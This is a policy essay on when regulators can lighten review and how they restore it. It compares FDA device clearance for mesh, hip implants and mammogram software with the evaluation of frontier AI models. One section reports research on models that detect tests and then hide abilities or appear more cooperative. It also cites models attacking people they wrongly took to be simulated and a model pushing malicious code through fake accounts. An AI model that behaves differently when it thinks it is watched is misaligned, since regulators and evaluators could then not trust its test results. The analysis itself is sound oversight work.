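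However, some scores will get worse by chance. If a developer compares two identical models on 40 tests, about two of the tests will show a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. A rule that no score may get worse would therefore fail many harmless updates, but a rule with some tolerance could let small increases in risk build up over successive updates. Repeating the tests whose scores got worse would help distinguish real changes from noise.

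### When models suspect a test

A mammogram program processes a test image exactly as it does a patient's, but a language model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways a model could distort results if it recognizes that it is being tested. It might hide a dangerous ability so as to avoid restrictions, or appear more honest and cooperative than it would be in ordinary use. Hiding an ability would directly help a model qualify under the Code, so developers must guard against it when they run the benchmarks.

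Suppose suspicion makes a model behave well in a share *a* of tests, and it misbehaves at a rate *m* in the others. The measured rate is then:

measured rate = (1 − *a*) × *m*

Very different models can get the same score:

| Tests in which suspicion ensures good behaviour | Misbehaviour in the other tests | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 3% |
| 40% | 5% | 3% |
| 70% | 10% | 3% |
| 90% | 30% | 3% |

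In ordinary use, the model in the last row would misbehave ten times as often as the model in the first row if neither suspects it is being tested.

Anthropic has published figures that bear on *a*. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that test awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. If the same shares applied in the sandbox test, and awareness always led to good behaviour, the corrected rates would be 3.1 / 0.57 ≈ 5.4% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3 / 0.64 ≈ 5.2% for Opus 5.5. The models would still look similar, but Mythos 5.2 would have a slightly higher rate than Opus 5.5 instead of a slightly lower one.

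Using AISI's 96% instead would give a corrected rate of 78%. That is surely far too high, because a model can consider that it is in a test without acting on the thought. The 96% also doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real work. If it had the same thought in 96% of real tasks, its behaviour in tests could still be a good guide to its behaviour in real work. A regulator would also need the figure for ordinary use.

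Suspecting that it is in a simulation does not always improve a model's behaviour, either. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks it is in a simulation.

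Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes the opposite effect, in which removing test awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced that behaviour. The direction may depend on whether the model treats the scenario as a test of its conduct or as unreal. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic estimates neither the direction nor the size of the effect for Mythos 5.2.

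This uncertainty also affects how to interpret the improvement since Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of being tested. The same question applies to GPT-6.2, whose system card, as Mowshowitz reported in November, lists more signs that Astra detected when OpenAI was evaluating it. If awareness tends to improve behaviour, an equal score from a more aware model is weak evidence that it behaves worse than the earlier model when it isn't being tested.

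Better tests can reduce the problem. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built realistic tests of whether models would sabotage safety research. Four earlier models were close to chance at telling these tests from real use. Newer models may be better at it, and Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at hiding their awareness of being tested. Developers can also monitor models outside formal tests, as OpenAI does during training and internal use, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

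### The case for comparison

Despite these problems, testing every model from scratch would waste testers' limited time. A team that spends 20 business days on each model can assess about 12 a year, and Anthropic alone released at least four in the five months from June 9, 2026. If one of those had been a cheaper version of an earlier model and had no new abilities, a month of outside testing would probably have revealed little.

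Outside testing can also stop. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the Mythos 5 incident, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says it could resume most of its work only around October 1, after several teams had strengthened security. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 during the pause. An evaluator with a backlog has good reason to focus on the models that have changed most.

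Comparison can also show what a single result cannot. A 3% rate of sandbox violations is hard to interpret alone because it depends on how tempting the testers made the scenarios. If two models face the same scenarios, the difference between their rates depends much less on that choice, provided that the models are about equally aware that they are being tested. OpenAI could tell that the omissions in GPT-6.2 were an increase only because it had run the same tests on GPT-6.

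Comparison saves evaluators time, and its effect on safety depends on how they use that time. METR could not put an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities because it had too few hard tasks. Building more of them would probably improve safety more than repeating the old tasks on a model that has barely changed.

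## A procedure for lightening review and restoring it

The six steps below combine lessons from rules and mistakes in medical devices, gene therapy, aviation and frontier AI. No regulator has adopted them, and nobody has tested them as a set.

1. Fix the unit to release: a technique in a stated use, a class of models, one product or one developer.
2. State the hazard: what could go wrong, who would be hurt and how badly.
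3. Check whether the past evidence covers the new member of the unit.
4. Check that people would notice the remaining failures and could reverse them.
5. Choose the smallest reduction in review that saves real effort.
6. Set in advance what will restore full review.

A poor answer at one step limits the later steps but doesn't have to end the process. The FDA's 2020 decision on mammogram software was weak at steps 3 and 4 but defensible, because it kept the test before each sale, which Harrison.ai's exemption would have removed.

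### The steps and their difficulties

For medical devices, it is usually most useful to lighten review for a technique in a stated use, such as neural networks that mark suspicious spots on mammograms for a radiologist to check. Lightening review for a use alone would include untested techniques, while doing so for everything a developer makes would extend it to uses nobody has tested. But people may ignore the stated use. The FDA has cleared surgical mesh and sheets of processed tissue for general soft-tissue repair, and surgeons widely use them in breast reconstruction. The agency stated in March 2019 that it had never cleared or approved that use, according to *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k)*. General-purpose AI models have too many uses to list, so it makes more sense to lighten their review one risk at a time, as the European Code does, though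 the regulator then has to keep checking which models qualify.

For step 2, medical regulators are working on a scheme that may suit other AI too. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on devices built on generative AI, which it thinks may bring risks that older AI devices do not. These products range from information tools for patients to systems that can start clinical orders. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the FDA's two measures of risk: how independently a device acts and how much a wrong output matters. The first measure is especially useful for AI, because a familiar model becomes riskier when it is allowed to act alone.

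A written list of hazards can also narrow people's attention to what they already expect. Boeing had safety documents for the 737 MAX, but they did not reflect later changes to MCAS. A partial remedy is to treat any serious harm not on the list as a reason to restore review.

Step 3 is to check whether the old record came from the same version in similar conditions, from uses independent enough for the 3/*N* rule, and from people who would have reported failures. Applied strictly, this step would keep nearly every AI product under full review forever, because each retraining produces a version with no record. A regulator can avoid this by checking which parts of the old record still apply to the new version. The hazards and test methods often do, even when the accuracy does not, so the regulator can skip the work of deciding what to test and still require the test.

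Step 4 depends on how much harm happens before anyone reacts, which is roughly:

harm = uses per month × extra failure rate × months until correction

If a program reads 100,000 scans a month, a bad update adds one error per 1,000 scans, and correction takes six months, the update affects 600 patients. A trial release at 5,000 scans a month would affect 30. But a small release also produces fewer errors for anyone to notice, so correction may take longer unless somebody checks a sample of the scans.

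Correction can be slow. The FDA worries that users may not notice a program getting worse, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. Of the 182 recall events that Lee and colleagues found for AI devices, 108 were still open when the study ended, 20 of them for more than three years. An open recall may mean unfinished paperwork rather than a faulty device still in use, so these figures are only a rough guide to the delay.

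The reductions available at step 5, from smallest to largest, are dropping tests of unchanged parts, agreeing on future changes in advance, accepting comparisons, assigning a lower class, and granting an exemption. The smallest reduction is not always the best choice, because trimming a review that catches nothing leaves most of a useless burden in place. With the older mammogram software, changing the main test made more sense than shortening it. Small reductions also add up, so a regulator should record the total since the last full review.

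The triggers in step 6 can be a serious harm, a change in the product or its use, missing data, or a set date. If a trigger relies on reports, people have a reason not to report problems. By the time a trigger is met, hospitals, patients and companies depend on the product, so officials may hesitate to apply their own rule. At least one trigger should therefore take effect automatically.

### Change control plans

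A manufacturer normally needs a new 510(k) for a significant change to a cleared device, which is awkward for frequently retrained software. The FDA first proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, in a 2019 discussion paper, according to Healthcare Dive. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original submission, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without filing again.

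The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan include a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their effects. A change outside the plan can still require a new submission, and the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding whether it does (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

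Under such a plan, the company behind the hypothetical stroke program could retrain its network every six months, test each version on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data, and release it only if it caught at least 88% of blockages without raising more false alarms. If a version failed, hospitals would keep the old one. The plan would not cover a new claim that scans without an alert could wait until morning.

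The law also limits predicate creep. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4*, the FDA can clear a plan for changes to a 510(k) device only if the device would remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. If reviewers tolerated a loss of 2 percentage points against the predicate, five updates under one plan could lose 2 points in total, while five separate clearances, each using the previous version as its predicate, could lose 10. Other companies can use only the version from before the changes as a predicate, so they can't build on a decline under the plan. But if the updates improve the device, a rival still has to match only the older, weaker version.

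The main weakness is that the FDA approves the test but the company judges the results. Suppose a retrained version of the stroke program really catches 85% of blockages. On a test of 200 strokes, it would reach 88% by luck about one time in seven. If the company trained five such versions whose errors were independent, at least one would pass slightly more than half the time. A plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and require fresh test scans. The law allows the FDA to set performance requirements and to require notification if a device does not work as intended under its plan.

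Few companies had plans at first. Almarie and colleagues found them in the summaries of 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%). The share was 12% in radiology (15 of 125) and 30% in other fields (13 of 43), although radiology companies have complained most about repeated submissions. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) reports that the FDA issued its final guidance only in December 2024, which may partly explain the low total. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for adopting such plans, so other countries may follow.

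A plan covers changes to one device. It would let Harrison.ai update a cleared product more easily, but not release a different one.

### Clearances that lapse and studies ordered later

A product with a time-limited clearance leaves the market on a set date unless the manufacturer has supplied the missing evidence, which relieves officials of the usual burden of proving harm. British regulators have considered an "airlock" of this kind, which would let software with little evidence go on sale for a limited period under continuous monitoring. It was not yet in force when *AI in imaging* described it in early 2024.

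Medicines regulators have used a similar arrangement for more than 30 years, approving some drugs on preliminary evidence while the company runs further trials. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* reports that many of these drugs never completed the trials or failed to show a benefit in them. The paper still favours conditional clearance for radiology AI, and argues that regulators could be stricter because feedback on accuracy arrives in real time. That seems too hopeful for cancer screening, where checking a result may take a biopsy or a year of follow-up. It is more plausible for the stroke program, since doctors usually find out within hours whether an artery was blocked.

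An expiry date also holds only if the officials in charge keep to it. The FDA's pandemic waivers of April 2020 were temporary, but AuntMinnie reports that the health department tried to make some of them permanent nine months later. To prevent this, a rule could allow an extension only if the manufacturer has produced specified data.

The FDA can also order a manufacturer to study a product already on sale. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012) lists the permitted grounds:

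- failure would be reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health;
- doctors are expected to use the device considerably in children;
- the device is meant to stay in the body for more than a year;
- the device sustains or supports life outside a medical facility.

Diagnostic software would usually have to qualify under one of the first two. According to Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), the agency has acknowledged that it lacks the resources to expand such studies significantly, even where the power applies.

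### How long it took to restore review for mesh and hips

The FDA cleared the first mesh made specifically for pelvic organ prolapse in 2001, and manufacturers developed an estimated 100 synthetic meshes, according to *The Role of Vaginal Mesh Procedures in Pelvic Organ Prolapse Surgery*. The table compares the FDA's timelines for these products and for metal-on-metal hips.

| Step | Mesh for prolapse | Metal-on-metal hips |
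|---|---|---|
| First official warning | October 2008 | September 2008 (Australian registry) |
| FDA orders studies | January 2012 | May 2011 |
| FDA proposes full approval | April 2014 | January 2013 |
| Final order | January 2016 | February 2016 |
| Deadline for applications | July 2018 | May 2016 |
| Time from warning to deadline | 9 years 9 months | 7 years 8 months |

The hip implants took longer than the table suggests. In August 2001, an expert panel advised keeping them in class III because there was too little information to write special controls. Yet manufacturers could keep using the 510(k) route until the FDA issued an order requiring premarket approval, fourteen and a half years later. That order, *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval* (2016), cites the panel's advice and adds that nothing learned since supported a different conclusion.

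The law requires part of the delay. The FDA must publish a proposal, hold a panel meeting and consider comments before it can require full approval for such products. Manufacturers then have 90 days from the final order or 30 months from the final classification, whichever is later. The hips had been in class III for years, so their makers got 90 days. Mesh had only just moved into class III, and its deadline fell exactly 30 months after the order. The products stayed on sale in the meantime, as Public Citizen complains in *Banning sales of surgical mesh*.

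The FDA had the faster option of banning the mesh. It can ban a device that poses an unreasonable and substantial risk, and in urgent cases the ban can take effect as soon as the agency proposes it. But in 2014 the FDA refused Public Citizen's request for a ban, saying its concerns did not justify one.

In April 2019 the FDA rejected the last three applications for prolapse mesh and ordered the two manufacturers to stop selling their products. Two months earlier, an expert panel had advised that mesh should have to be more effective at 36 months than repair without mesh, and about as safe, which was a much harder test than equivalence to another mesh. Boston Scientific (2019), which made two of the three products, objected that the decision would severely limit women's treatment options.

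Results from the ordered studies of these products came out in 2021 and 2022, about ten years after the first orders and after the products had left the market. At 36 months, mesh was about as safe and effective as repair without it. The FDA still considers that the risks of mesh outweigh its benefits, because mesh can wear through tissue and brought no extra benefit to offset this. The average patient therefore probably lost little from the products' removal, though women whose earlier repairs had failed might have lost more. If a 36-month study had been required at the first clearance in 2001, its results could have come out around 2006, before the first warning.

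The evidence for restoring review may also cover only older products. The FDA's 2011 safety review drew on research from 1996 to 2011, and most of the meshes in it have since left the market, according to *The international discussion and the new regulations concerning transvaginal mesh implants*. Whether an older product's record is good or bad, it is uncertain evidence about newer ones.

The agency did choose well which products to reclassify, since a rule against all mesh would have removed useful ones. It moved only mesh placed through the vagina for prolapse to class III, and left mesh for urinary incontinence in class II. It ordered studies of the mini-sling, a newer kind of incontinence mesh, and by April 2024 they had shown that mini-slings worked as well as traditional slings and had similar complications.

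For metal-on-metal hip implants, the laboratory tests also had to change. Researchers examined more than 2,000 failed implants and found more wear than the manufacturers' tests had predicted before clearance. The FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* describes how the agency then helped develop tests with more extreme loads, and it lists no approved metal-on-metal total hip on the US market. If the FDA had restored review but accepted the old tests, it could have approved implants with the same faults.

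### Devices cleared on discredited predicates

When a predicate turns out to be dangerous, the devices cleared by comparison with it normally keep their clearances. Manufacturers can often still use the predicate to get new devices cleared, because a voluntary recall does not disqualify it, as *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* points out. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* cites a finding that 4.3% of 510(k) devices relied on a predicate with an ongoing recall.

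*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced 74 meshes cleared between 2013 and 2015 and found that 12 (16%) descended from at least one of three meshes recalled for flaws in design or materials, including five that descended from all three. The recalled meshes had been on sale for three to five years before their recalls, long enough for other manufacturers to cite them as predicates. *The Interconnected Ancestral Network of Hip Arthroplasty Device Approval* found that 32 of 51 hip devices (63%) authorised in the year to May 2020 were linked to predicates recalled for design problems.

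A device descended from a recalled one may not have inherited its fault. Hip devices are so closely related that we should almost expect a new one to have a recalled ancestor, yet a new stem may share nothing with the cup that failed. A regulator would need to check each descendant for the particular flaw. When a predicate is recalled for its design, a rule set in advance could require every manufacturer that relied on it to show within six months that its own device lacks the fault. The European Code gives AI developers the same period when a reference model loses its status.

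Without such a rule, withdrawing a clearance can be legally difficult. The FDA cleared Menaflex, a knee implant, then decided this was a mistake and rescinded the clearance. *Court of Appeals Holds that FDA Does Not Have Inherent Authority* (Mullen, 2014) describes how a federal appeals court overturned the rescission. Rescission would have moved the product from class II to class III, and Congress had provided a separate procedure for reclassification. One judge dissented, arguing that the agency had always been able to correct its errors. The majority called its ruling narrow, so it may not apply where a product would stay in class II and need only a new 510(k). Even so, it is safer to write down the power to reverse a decision at the start than to rely on inferring it later.

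### An image detector for an established use

For example, a new neural network might mark possible cancers on mammograms while a radiologist reads every image. It is clear what is being reviewed, and the hazards are familiar. Past reviews establish what to test, but not how accurate this network is. Missed cancers are still hard to notice, and the harm to the patient is still irreversible.

This supports a modest reduction in review. The company would still file a 510(k), with a change control plan for retraining. Once an expensive study had shown that radiologists read better with the company's software, later versions could skip that study if the display and instructions stayed the same and accuracy on new scans did not fall. Full review would return if pooled data from many clinics showed more missed cancers, if the company changed how the marks appear, or if three years passed without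 evidence about patients.

A regulator in a country short of radiologists might go further and accept accuracy tests alone, even for a company's first product. The Swedish MASAI trial makes this more reasonable than it was ten years ago. A stricter regulator would object that the trial covered only one system, and that accurate software does not always help radiologists. The two regulators disagree mainly about how far one good result applies to other companies' products, and large trials of two or three other systems could resolve much of that disagreement.

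### A language model that matches the frontier of two years ago

Suppose a developer releases a language model about as capable as the best of two years ago, and anyone can already download models just as good. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, building the new model took about a thirty-sixth of the computation needed then. Many companies can afford that, so fully evaluating every such model would use up outside evaluators' time.

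Each release from heightened review should apply to one named risk and cover only models whose measured abilities, with the same tools, do not exceed those of the free models. A release for cyberattack risk would not cover a company that used the model to advise patients, and that use would still need medical device review. Past evidence covers a new model's abilities fairly well if testers run the same tests on it and on the free models. It covers the new model's behaviour less well, because another developer's model may refuse different requests or mislead users in different ways.

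Step 4 gives an odd result. Misuse of downloaded models is hard to detect and nobody can recall the copies, but keeping the new model under full review would not change either problem. The relevant measure is the new model's marginal risk, which could be small even though the total risk is not.

A sensible reduction would drop outside evaluation for the risks on which the model matches the free ones, and keep a short test of its abilities, basic safeguards and incident reporting. Full review would return if:

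- testers found a dangerous ability that earlier tests had missed;
- the model became much cheaper or easier to misuse than the free ones;
- the developer gave it new tools or let it act for longer without supervision.

Publishing the weights would need a separate decision beforehand, since restoring review afterwards would achieve little.

Regulators could reasonably disagree about the baseline. A regulator that compares the model with everything now available would lighten review. One that uses a baseline like California's, which excludes other foundation models, might keep the model under review because the free models are themselves dangerous. The choice depends partly on whether criminals already use the free models or are held back by the trouble of running them, which regulators could investigate.

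### A new training or agent method on an old model

The third case deserves the least reduction in review. The model has been in use for two years with few problems, and a company then trains it further with a new method or connects it to software that lets it plan and carry out long tasks. This can look like the smallest change of the three because the model's name and most of its weights may be the same.

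Reviewers have to assess the model and the method together. A model's record on single questions is not enough to justify lighter review of long tasks, even if it makes mistakes just as rarely at each step. If it makes a serious mistake in one step out of 1,000, the probability of at least one in a 300-step task is 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26%. This assumes that mistakes are independent and that the system never corrects them. A good agent may catch some, but it may also build on a mistake for the next hundred steps. On the FDA's two measures, the model is more independent in long tasks, and its errors may matter more because no person checks each step.

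The developer should therefore test the complete system again for every hazard the method could affect. It can save effort on the rest of the review, for example by reusing an earlier review of how it protects the model from theft. A change control plan would help only if it had described the method in advance, so it can't cover a method invented after the plan was written.

Deciding who should start the review is harder. The new method may come from a customer or a researcher who publishes it, so the original developer may not know about it. A cautious regulator would make whoever adds the method responsible for testing it. That is fair for a large company selling an agent to hospitals, but unworkable for thousands of people who connect models to their own small programs.

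Another regulator might instead require developers to retest their widely used older models every six months with the best public methods, and to restore full review if the results rise sharply. This catches methods that nobody reported, though up to six months late. It fails for downloaded models whose developers have lost interest or gone out of business, so a public body would have to test those itself.
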